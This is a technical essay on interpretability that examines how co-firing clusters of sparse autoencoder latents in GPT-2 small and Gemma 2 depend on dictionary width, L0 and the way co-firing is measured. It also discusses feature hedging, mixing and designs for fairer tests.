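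Some latents fire so often that width hardly affects them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. When they removed the directions these latents span from the model's activations and trained a new SAE, far fewer dense latents appeared, so the latents seem to reflect something in the model. Some of them track position in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, which fits the position-like latents that had the most links before pruning in GPT-2. Two independent latents that each fire on 30% of tokens have a Jaccard similarity of 0.18 at any width. A few chance links among such latents would make up a noticeable share of a 768-latent graph but a negligible share of a 49,152-latent one. However, Sun and colleagues found that many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions,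 and the two latents in such a pair probably rarely fire together.

### The cap of 200 latents

A cluster of 200 latents is 26% of the narrowest GPT-2 dictionary and 0.4% of the widest. Suppose each dictionary contains one cluster of exactly 200 and no other links. The average group size, with every isolated latent as a group of one, is

$$\frac{768}{568 + 1} \approx 1.35, \qquad \frac{49{,}152}{48{,}952 + 1} \approx 1.004.$$

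The largest cluster is the same size in both cases, but the average falls almost to its minimum. A cap proportional to dictionary width would have its own problems, because a 26% cap would allow a cluster of 12,800 latents in the widest dictionary and a 0.4% cap would allow only three in the narrowest.

Leaving out the isolated latents removes this dilution, but the cap still affects the mean cluster size. For example, a narrow dictionary with one cluster of 200 latents and 20 clusters of three would have a mean cluster size of 12.4. A dictionary 64 times as wide, with one cluster of 200 and 1,280 clusters of three, would have a mean of 3.2. The ordinary clusters stay the same size, and the mean falls because the large cluster, whose size comes from the cap, has less weight in the average.

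Even if the links were random, the cap would leave the widest dictionary with smaller clusters, and a smaller share of its latents in them, than the narrowest. Suppose one adds links between randomly chosen latents until the largest group reaches 200. In a random graph, one group starts to take over once the average latent has more than one neighbour. The narrowest dictionary passes that point and reaches about 1.15 neighbours per latent, because 200 is about a quarter of its latents. The widest stops at about 0.9. By the standard formulas for random graphs, roughly two thirds of the narrowest dictionary's latents are then in clusters, with a mean size of about six, compared with just under 60% in the widest, with a mean size of about four.

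Real co-firing graphs have many more isolated latents than this, so these figures can't be used to estimate the actual bias. But they show that the cap can lower both prevalence and cluster size even when the relationships between latents stay the same.

### Rare latents, dead latents and weak firings

A single shared token can link two rare latents. If each fires twice in the whole sample and they share one token, they fire on three tokens in total and their Jaccard similarity is 1/3, which is high enough to link them under most plausible cut-offs. The only other possible values for such a pair are 0 and 1. In the widest GPT-2 dictionary, the average latent fires about 1,250 times in 2.048 million tokens, but the rarest fire much less often.

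Chance alone creates few of these links. If 5,000 latents fired twice each at random, they would form 12.5 million pairs, each with a chance of about two in a million of sharing a token, so about 24 pairs would be linked. But one unusual document can activate several rare latents on the same few tokens, linking them even if they are largely unrelated elsewhere. Such links mostly produce clusters of two or three. Since rare latents are more common in wide dictionaries, these small clusters raise prevalence there and hide some of the decline. They also lower the mean cluster size, which exaggerates the decline on that measure.

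Links between rare latents may not reappear in a retrained dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares nine dictionaries that differ only in their random seed. About 35% of the latents appeared in just one of them. The latents that fired most often appeared in all nine, and the ones unique to a single dictionary fired least. Longer training increased the overlap between dictionaries.

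Latents that fire rarely can also look more isolated than they are. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a latent in one kind of dictionary as new if its best match in another has a Jaccard similarity below 0.1. To measure the effect of rarity, the paper compared the real latents with random sets of tokens of the same size, which also routinely fell below 0.1. Real latents overlapped with their counterparts more than the random sets did, but rarity had inflated the raw count of new latents. A co-firing graph with a Jaccard cut-off has the same weakness, and wider dictionaries contain more rare latents.

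A dead latent, one that never fires in the sample, can't have links, so it counts as isolated. If 10% of the live latents belong to clusters and a fifth of the dictionary is dead, the measured prevalence is 8%. Clarke and colleagues mention possible dead latents only in their large dictionaries, and they give no count. If the share of dead latents grows with width, it exaggerates the decline in prevalence and in the average cluster size that includes isolated latents, but the mean size of clusters of two or more is unaffected. Leaving dead latents out of the denominator removes the exaggeration.

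Clarke and colleagues ignored GPT-2 activations below 1.5 at every width. In the wide dictionaries, this removed almost a third of all firings, since L0 is 42 to 44 without the cut-off and about 30 with it. Suppose two latents fire on exactly the same tokens and the cut-off removes 30% of each one's firings, independently of the other. Both still count as firing on 49% of those tokens and at least one does on 91%, so their Jaccard similarity drops from 1 to 0.54. If the cut-off removes their firings on the same tokens, the similarity stays at 1.

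The effect on the trend depends on how activation strengths change with width, which Clarke and colleagues don't report, and it could go either way:

- Suppose a narrow dictionary represents a token with two latents at right angles, each with a strength of 1.2. The cut-off deletes both. A wide dictionary with one merged latent represents the same token at a strength of 1.7, which survives. The narrow dictionary loses co-firing that was really there, so the cut-off hides some of the decline.
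- If the cut-off deletes the weak firings of a partly absorbed parent latent, a wide dictionary loses a real link, which exaggerates the decline.

A cut-off based on firing rates would avoid the problem of scale. Levinson used a similar cut-off because co-firing counts are hard to reproduce in BatchTopK dictionaries, where whether a latent fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. Levinson used 5 million tokens to set a threshold for each latent so that it fired about as often as under the original rule, then counted co-firing with these thresholds. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU latents already have individual thresholds, so they need a different treatment. A commenter on *Broken Latents*, a post on SAEs and co-occurrence, suggested that it might be necessary to correct for JumpReLU before comparing the activation strengths of Gemma latents.

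### Five ways to score the same co-firing

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) compares Jaccard similarity with four other measures of co-occurrence on a Gemma Scope dictionary. The table gives all five measures for the ten-token example from the first section, in which A fires on five tokens, B on four and C on one. The last two columns give the value that two independent latents with average firing rates would score.

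| Measure | Definition | A and B | A and C | Chance value, 768 latents | Chance value, 49,152 latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple matching | Share of tokens on which both fire or both are silent | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.925 | 0.999 |
| Jaccard | Shared tokens over tokens on which at least one fires | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.0003 |
| Dice | Twice the shared tokens over the sum of both firing counts | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.039 | 0.0006 |
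| Overlap | Shared tokens over the firings of the rarer latent | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.039 | 0.0006 |
| Phi | Correlation between the two on–off patterns | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The overlap coefficient ranks A and C first, and the other four rank A and B first. The chance values are more important for the width trend. They fall with width for Jaccard, Dice and overlap, and rise for simple matching, where two rare latents look almost identical because both are nearly always silent. Only phi keeps the same baseline at every width:

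$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{p(i \text{ and } j) - p(i)\,p(j)}{\sqrt{p(i)\,(1-p(i))\,p(j)\,(1-p(j))}}.$$

Phi also gives more weight than Jaccard to the links between a rare parent and its $n$ equally common children, about $1/\sqrt{n}$ each instead of $1/n$. It doesn't solve the problem of tiny samples, since two latents that fire twice each and share one token have a phi of about 0.5.

Li and colleagues used the layer-12 dictionary of Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, counted a latent as firing if its activation exceeded 1, and counted two latents as co-firing if both fired in the same block of 256 tokens. For each measure, they used spectral clustering to divide the latents into a few large groups, which they call lobes. This method takes the number of groups as an input and assigns every latent to one of them, so it requires no link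 cut-off and leaves no latent isolated.

Li and colleagues found a lobe for code and mathematics with all five measures. When they used phi to form three lobes, the other latents split mainly into a lobe for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. They also tested whether latents in the same lobe have similar directions. In one test, they grouped latents by direction and compared the groups with the lobes. In the other, they trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. Phi gave the best match between lobes and directions. With phi, the direction-based groups matched the lobes 954 standard deviations better than shuffled groups did, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations better than with random directions.

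The structure that persisted across measures is very coarse. It divides thousands of latents by the type of document they fire on, whereas Clarke and colleagues study small groups that fire on the same token. Counting in 256-token blocks also raises the similarity expected by chance. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 41, a latent whose firings were spread evenly would appear in about 47% of blocks. Two such latents firing independently would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.31, compared with 0.001 when counting by token. Real firings come in bunches, so the true figure is lower, but the window size clearly matters as much as the formula. Li and colleagues compared the measures at only one width and one L0, so their comparison doesn't show whether the width trend would hold under a different measure.

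For finer structure, the choice of measure can determine whether a graph can be built at all. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) builds hierarchies of latents for image models, using either conditional co-firing or similarity between directions. One of its dictionaries uses matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, each chosen to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced this method to SAEs. Conditional co-firing in the matching pursuit dictionary was too low to build a graph from.

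### What survives

Comparing co-firing with what independence would predict is more reliable than comparing raw co-firing rates, because the baseline $p(i)\,p(j)$ falls along with the firing rates. Clarke and colleagues found pairs that co-fired more often than this baseline even in large dictionaries, so the counting method didn't create the clusters.

The shrinking of the above-chance group is weaker evidence that latents become more independent than it seems, because the group is measured as a share of all pairs. Suppose every latent has five above-chance partners at every width. Above-chance pairs then make up 0.65% of all pairs in the narrowest dictionary and 0.01% in the widest, a 64-fold drop, even though each latent has as many partners as before. A shrinking share therefore shows only that latents don't gain partners in proportion to the width. Showing that they become more independent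 would require counting each latent's above-chance partners, which Clarke and colleagues don't report.

The baseline is also too low if some tokens activate many more latents than others. Suppose half the tokens have 10 active latents and half have 50, with the latents chosen at random. L0 is still 30, but the average token has 635 co-firing pairs instead of 435, and every pair has a lift of about 1.4. This lift comes only from the variation in how many latents each token activates. An effect of this size can't explain pairs with a lift in the hundreds, but it could account for many that are only slightly above chance.

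The mean size of clusters of two or more is the better of the two size measures because isolated and dead latents can't dilute it. Clarke and colleagues also saw the decline most clearly in this measure. Two of the biases still lower it as the dictionary widens, because the cap gives one large cluster less weight and rare latents add small clusters. I therefore trust the direction of the trend more than its magnitude. Clusters probably do get somewhat smaller, but the published plots can't show how much of the decline would remain with a different cap.

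### A fairer design

A better test would use dictionaries from the same layer with the same L0. L0 should be measured after any activation cut-off, because that value determines how many pairs co-fire. The test would also need more text for the wide dictionaries. In 2.048 million tokens, the average latent fires 80,000 times at width 768 but only 1,250 times at width 49,152. Giving the widest dictionary 131 million tokens would raise its average to 80,000. Latents that still fire fewer than, say, 100 times should be left out of the graph, and the number excluded should be reported.

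The next step is a null model that keeps each latent's firing rate and each token's number of active latents, and randomises everything else:

1. Pick two tokens and two latents, such that the first latent fires only on the first token and the second latent only on the second.
2. Swap them, so that each latent now fires on the other token. Both latents still fire as often as before, and both tokens still have as many active latents.
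3. Repeat until the original pattern is gone, then count co-firing in the shuffled data.

A link that is stronger in the real data than in many shuffled copies is evidence of a real relationship, but the threshold must account for the number of pairs tested. If one pair in 1,000 passed by chance, the narrowest dictionary would have about 295 false links and the widest about 1.2 million, and the trend would reverse. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false links among those kept, avoids this.

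*Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* describes a working version of this step. It takes a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 131,000 latents for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, draws 200 activation samples per latent, and repeats the procedure 30 times. It keeps only links that recur across the repeats more reliably than links in null trials, with a false discovery rate of 0.1. This leaves 57,047 links, fewer than one for every two latents. The procedure doesn't cap cluster size. The author describes the groups as linguistically coherent but only weakly aligned with the similarity of the latents' directions. The post covers only one width, so it doesn't measure a trend.

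Finally, the results should include the full distributions of cluster sizes and of above-chance partners per latent, not just averages. In the invented example of one cluster of 200 among many clusters of three, the full distribution would show that the ordinary clusters had stayed the same. Training several dictionaries with different seeds at each width would show how much these numbers vary by chance, and so how large a difference between widths has to be to suggest a real effect.

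## Whether the number of active latents explains the change

Clusters in Gemma 2 2B get smaller as L0 falls, so a dictionary that is both wider and sparser would have smaller clusters even if width had no effect. Separating the effects of width and L0 requires knowing how L0 alone affects co-firing and whether L0 fell as width increased in the dictionaries that Clarke and colleagues measured.

### Co-firing pairs per token

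If every token has exactly L0 active latents, each active latent has L0 − 1 partners. Counting each pair once gives

$$\text{co-firing pairs per token} = \frac{\text{L0}\,(\text{L0}-1)}{2}.$$

If the number of active latents varies between tokens, the average number of pairs is higher by half that number's variance. The table shows the formula's results for the three L0 values that Clarke and colleagues give for the 16,384-latent dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The other rows assume that all latents fire equally often and independently.

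| | L0 of 22 | L0 of 80 | L0 of 445 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-firing pairs per token | 231 | 3,160 | 98,790 |
| Average firing rate | 0.13% | 0.49% | 2.7% |
| Co-firings of an average pair per million tokens | 1.7 | 24 | 736 |
| Chance Jaccard | 0.0007 | 0.0024 | 0.014 |
| Lift needed for a Jaccard of 0.1 | 135 | 37 | 6.7 |

A twentyfold rise in L0 multiplies the number of pairs of latents active on a token by more than 400. The other rows depend almost entirely on the firing rate, L0/M, so halving L0 has the same effect on them as doubling the width. Lowering L0 from 445 to 22 covers the same range of firing rates as widening a GPT-2 dictionary from about 1,100 to 22,000 latents at an L0 of 30. The counting problems that exaggerate the width trend therefore affect the L0 trend too.

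The number of latent pairs that fire together on each token distinguishes widening a dictionary from lowering its L0. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80. Widening it to 65,536 latents at the same L0 leaves 3,160 pairs on each token but spreads them over 16 times as many possible pairs. Cutting L0 to 20 at the original width gives the same average firing rate but leaves only 190 pairs on each token.

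In GPT-2 small, L0 rose with width before levelling off, with or without the strength cut-off. Without the cut-off, the number of pairs per token rose from 595 to about 900. If GPT-2 clusters respond to L0 as Gemma clusters do, the extra active latents should have made them larger, so the rise in L0 would not explain why they shrank.

The Gemma width results are less clear, because the most comparable dictionaries get slightly sparser as they widen. Between 16,384 and about 65,000 latents, the number of pairs of active latents per token falls by 14–23%. If Clarke and colleagues used these dictionaries, the lower L0 probably contributed to the decline.

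### One cluster at two values of L0

The only cluster that Clarke and colleagues compared at two values of L0 fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. In the layer-12 dictionary with an L0 of about 80, they describe four latents:

- A hub that is active in all the cases. Its own label is "one of", as in "one of our most popular packages".
- A latent for one out of a stated number, as in "one of five members".
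- A latent for "some of".
- A latent for "all of".

The hub latent stays active while the other three fire in different combinations. The "some of" and "all of" latents fire together on "most of". The "all of" latent and the latent for one out of a stated number fire together on phrases that imply the whole group, such as "both of" and "each of".

The phrase also tends to mean a smaller share, such as "many of", when the "some of" latent is stronger than the "all of" latent, and something closer to "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger. Clarke and colleagues sorted the phrases into categories by hand, and found it hardest to separate "one of" from "one of a stated number". Layer 18 has a similar cluster.

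In the dictionary with an L0 of 22, they found a similar cluster of five latents whose categories looked much more distinct. They took this as a sign that the sparser dictionary relies less on combinations, which the sparsity penalty could plausibly explain. The denser dictionary represents "most of" with three active latents, which is under 4% of its 80 active latents but would be 14% of 22. JumpReLU training adds a fixed penalty for each active latent, and this penalty is larger for sparser dictionaries. A weakly active "all of" latent may reduce the reconstruction error enough to outweigh the penalty at an L0 of 80 but not at 22.

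This comparison shows that the language model alone doesn't determine the amount of mixing, since both dictionaries have the same width and reconstruct the same layer, yet one appears to mix less. It doesn't show that sparser dictionaries generally have fewer or smaller clusters, because the cluster at an L0 of 22 isn't smaller than the one at 80. The comparison also covers only one concept in one pair of training runs, and dictionaries that differ only in their random seed can differ in about a third of their latents.

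"More distinct" is also a visual judgement, and categories that look more distinct could carry less information. Suppose that on "many of" the "some of" latent activates at 5 and the "all of" latent at 1. If a sparser dictionary zeroes the weaker one, "many of" looks the same as "some of", and the plot is tidier only because the dictionary has lost a distinction. Training a classifier on each dictionary's latents to tell "many of", "most of" and "almost all of" apart would test this. If the sparser dictionary did as well as the denser one, its categories would be a real improvement.

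### When the dictionary has too few latents

Latents can also co-fire less because one latent represents several correlated features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this in dictionaries that are too narrow. They trained a dictionary with a single latent on activations built from two known orthogonal features, a parent and a child. The parent was present on 25% of inputs, and the child on a fifth of those inputs and no others.

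With one latent available, the clean solution is to represent the parent and ignore the child. The trained latent instead pointed partly towards the child, by about a quarter as much as towards the parent. A short calculation gives the same result. Let the latent's direction be at an angle $\theta$ from the parent towards the child, and let its strength be the input's projection onto that direction. The average squared error is then

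$$0.3 - 0.2\cos^2\theta - 0.05\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2.$$

The error is 0.050 at $\theta = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 0.038 at about 13°, where the child's component is 0.24 times the parent's. So the mixture comes from the reconstruction error. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't remove it in this case, because the child never appears without the parent and including the child doesn't make the latent fire more often.

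The two features occur together on 5% of inputs, but the dictionary has only one latent, so there is no co-firing. If a second latent represented the child cleanly, the two latents would co-fire with a Jaccard similarity of 0.2. If the second latent absorbed the parent, co-firing would drop to zero. An isolated latent in a narrow dictionary may therefore contain two features that occur together, and widening the dictionary would at first produce co-firing.

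A latent can mix two features even without a strict hierarchy between them. Chanin and colleagues also tried a second feature that was present on 20% of inputs with the first feature and 10% of those without it. The latent mixed the two when the L1 coefficient was 0.001 but not when it was 0.1, because here mixing does make the latent fire more often. When the second feature was rarer alongside the first than without it, the latent picked up a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger L1 penalty did not prevent this. A dictionary with two latents recovered both features, whether the correlation was positive or negative.

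To measure the problem in language models, they trained a dictionary, then continued training two copies of it on the same text, one with 64 new latents and one without. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new latents learned, the old latents should lose those parts. The "hedging degree" is how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones, minus how far they moved along random directions.

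At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they measured it at widths from 128 to 65,536. It was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below, and still above zero at 65,536. Varying L0 from about 5 to 200 had a small effect by comparison, mostly at the lowest L0 values in BatchTopK dictionaries. In one case they added a single latent, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links.

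Three of the seven GPT-2 dictionaries have fewer than 4,096 latents, so hedging may be strong in them, although the threshold could be different for GPT-2 small because its activations have a third as many dimensions. The Gemma dictionaries start at 16,384 latents, where hedging is already much lower. Prevalence falls with width in both models, so hedging in very narrow dictionaries can't be the whole explanation.

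Mixing can also create co-firing. Suppose five latents for different topics all contain a component of one common feature. With a weak sparsity penalty, an input with only the common feature could activate all five, forming a cluster. The five would stop firing together on such inputs once the common feature got its own latent. This would make clusters shrink as width grows, the opposite of the hiding effect. In a comment on an earlier set of toy models, Clarke called this kind of mixing a compelling driver of much of the co-firing behaviour, including its link to width. Nobody has measured which of the two effects is larger.

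Spare latents can also hide co-firing, because a dictionary can use them for merged latents like "red circle". Co-firing could therefore be low in dictionaries with too few latents or more than they need, and highest in between. Chanin and colleagues credit Demian Till with investigating the problem of merged latents.

### When too few latents may fire

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same kind of mixing in dictionaries that are wide enough but have too low an L0. Their smallest toy model has five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two are present on average. One feature is correlated with the other four. With an L0 of 2, the dictionary recovered all five features. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the dictionary moved away from it. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component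 of the first, with the same sign as the correlation. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

A larger toy model has 50 features with random correlations, of which an average of 11 are present at a time. At an L0 of 11, the dictionary again learned the true features. At 18, it learned many correct latents and some mixed ones. At 5, every latent was affected by mixing. This mixed dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary built from the true features and limited to the same L0. Researchers usually compare dictionaries by reconstruction error at equal L0, which here would lead them to choose the mixed dictionary over the correct one.

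Their worked example shows why. Two features have strength 1, the first is present alone on 40% of inputs, both are present on another 40%, and only one latent may fire. A latent for the first feature alone misses the second whenever both are present, so its average error is 0.4. A latent that combines them in proportions of 60 to 40 makes a small error whenever either feature is present, but its average error is 0.154. The dictionary reduces its error by firing one mixed latent where two separate latents should fire together.

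Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend this to any number of features. Suppose latent $i$ fires on some inputs where feature $j$ is present but its latent misses the cut. Let $A$ be that event, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of feature $j$ to latent $i$ changes the average error at the rate

$$-2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[\,m_i\,m_j \mid A\,].$$

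Strengths are positive, so the error falls, and the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum. The proof covers a simplified dictionary with no offsets and the same weights in the encoder and decoder. Taken literally, it predicts a positive mixture for any two features that compete in this way. In the toy experiments, however, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a minus sign. This may be because the trained dictionaries had offsets, which can represent the average input. The proof therefore gives stronger support to the general claim that a low L0 causes mixing than to predictions about which features will mix.

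For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the right L0 from how similar the latents' directions are. Latents that share a mixed-in feature point in more similar directions, so the average similarity should be lowest near the right L0. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate that the right L0 is about 200 to 250, and most public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. By this estimate, the two dictionaries behind the quantifier cluster are both too sparse, and the distinct categories at an L0 of 22 could result from mixing.

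Their estimate is open to doubt. The similarity curve is sometimes flat over a wide range of L0, and they recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. In their own check, classifiers that use 16 latents at once did best at an L0 close to the estimate. The first-letter experiments pointed to a much lower L0, but those experiments looked for the one or few latents that represent a letter, while a classifier with 16 latents can combine information spread across several of them.

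They also expect the right L0 to depend on width. When they trained a 25-latent dictionary on the 50-feature toy model, the best L0 dropped from 11 to about 7.6, because the narrow dictionary can represent only the more common features. An L0 of 7.6 would therefore be about 30% too low for a 50-latent dictionary.

This weakens the conclusion about GPT-2 small. L0 stayed between 42 and 44 while the width grew 16-fold, from 3,072 to 49,152. If the right L0 kept rising over that range, the wider dictionaries fell further below it, and mixing could have removed some of their clusters even though L0 itself never fell. Holding L0 constant therefore does not necessarily keep dictionaries equally close to the right L0.

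### A synthetic test with nested features

These arguments rely on small toy models or on the properties of an optimal dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tests whether training reaches such a solution when many features overlap. The experiment follows a protocol from a published list of open problems. It places 256 known features in 64 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles, and arranges them in 128 pairs. In a chosen share of the pairs, one feature appears only when the other does. The protocol crosses eleven values of this share with five L1 coefficients and three widths, for 165 settings with 20 training runs each.

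Plascencia ran ten of the settings under the exact protocol, 200 runs in all. In no run did every true feature have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. No run contained a merged latent, which is one that nearly equals a combination of two features, like the $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ direction in the absorption derivation. Individual features had matching latents in only 0.42% of cases.

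The table shows five of the ten settings. The true number of active features falls as more pairs are nested, because nested children are rarer.

| Nested share | L1 coefficient | Width | Median best cosine | Latents active per input | Features truly present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 123 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 78 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 115 | 6.1 |
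| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 115 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 120 | 6.1 |

The dictionaries reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but the share of latents that fired was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. The ratio was lowest for the 512-latent dictionary, which still had about 20 times as many active latents as active features. At these rates, two independent latents would have a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.13 to 0.32 by chance, so the clustering pipeline would find links everywhere, and those links would be very weak evidence of which features occur together.

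Plascencia doubled the number of updates in one setting, and the results barely changed. Training on small random batches, which is closer to normal practice, gave the same outcome in that setting and then across all 165 settings. None of the 3,300 runs showed full recovery or merging, though a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features. Increasing the width from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%, while the nested share had little effect. But nesting also made the child features up to 32 times rarer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity.

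Theory predicts that the best dictionary for one nested pair has one latent for the parent and one merged latent for parent and child. Training produced neither this dictionary nor the true features. Derivations about optimal dictionaries, including the $\sqrt{2}$ saving, Dorrell's condition and the argument about low L0, show which changes would lower the loss, but not that training reaches the optimum when many features share a small space. Plascencia points out that the theory covers two features and exact latent strengths, while the experiment had 256 features and a trained encoder, and that either difference could matter.

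The null result is a reason not to use the toy theory to predict how many clusters a real dictionary will contain, but it's weak evidence about whether real dictionaries merge features. The experiment's dictionaries had far too many active latents, so it didn't reach the oversparse range in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found mixing. Real dictionaries are also far sparser. In the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, less than 0.1% fire on a token, compared with 23–48% in this experiment. The experiment also used only L1 dictionaries and one random set of features. Finally, the first-letter experiments showed that absorption does occur in dictionaries trained on language models.

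### Changing width and L0 one at a time

The three readings and the mixing account lead to different expectations for the two experiments that would separate width from sparsity.

| Account | Lower L0, same width | Greater width, same L0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wider dictionaries isolate concepts | Clusters change little until L0 drops below the number of concepts on a token, then some concepts go missing | Clusters shrink, and general latents still fire on all their cases |
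| Wider dictionaries fragment concepts | Clusters shrink, and general latents miss more cases | Clusters shrink, and general latents miss more cases |
| Clusters follow graded structure | Neighbouring latents stop overlapping, abruptly in JumpReLU dictionaries and gradually in L1 ones | Clusters gain latents in L1 dictionaries and break up in JumpReLU ones |
| Narrow or oversparse dictionaries mix features | Single latents take over several correlated features, which hides co-firing | Mixed latents separate, until L0 becomes too low for the larger dictionary |

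Cluster size alone can't distinguish these accounts, because most of them are consistent with smaller clusters in both experiments. Measuring how often general latents fire on known cases of their concept would distinguish the isolation account from the fragmentation account. The first-letter results fit the fragmentation account, but they come from an unusually strict hierarchy. The most informative test of the graded account is to compare how L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries of several widths represent one curve, such as the days of the week.

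Two existing Gemma dictionaries can be used to test directly whether firing rate alone determines the clusters. One has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 22, and the other has about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 72. Their average firing rates are 0.13% and 0.11%, so their chance levels of co-firing are close, but a token has 231 co-firing pairs in the narrower dictionary and 2,556 in the wider one. If the two had similar clusters under the same link cut-off, firing rate would explain most of the trends with width and sparsity. Larger clusters in the wider dictionary would mean that the number of latents active on a token matters separately, and smaller ones would point to an effect of width beyond the firing rate.
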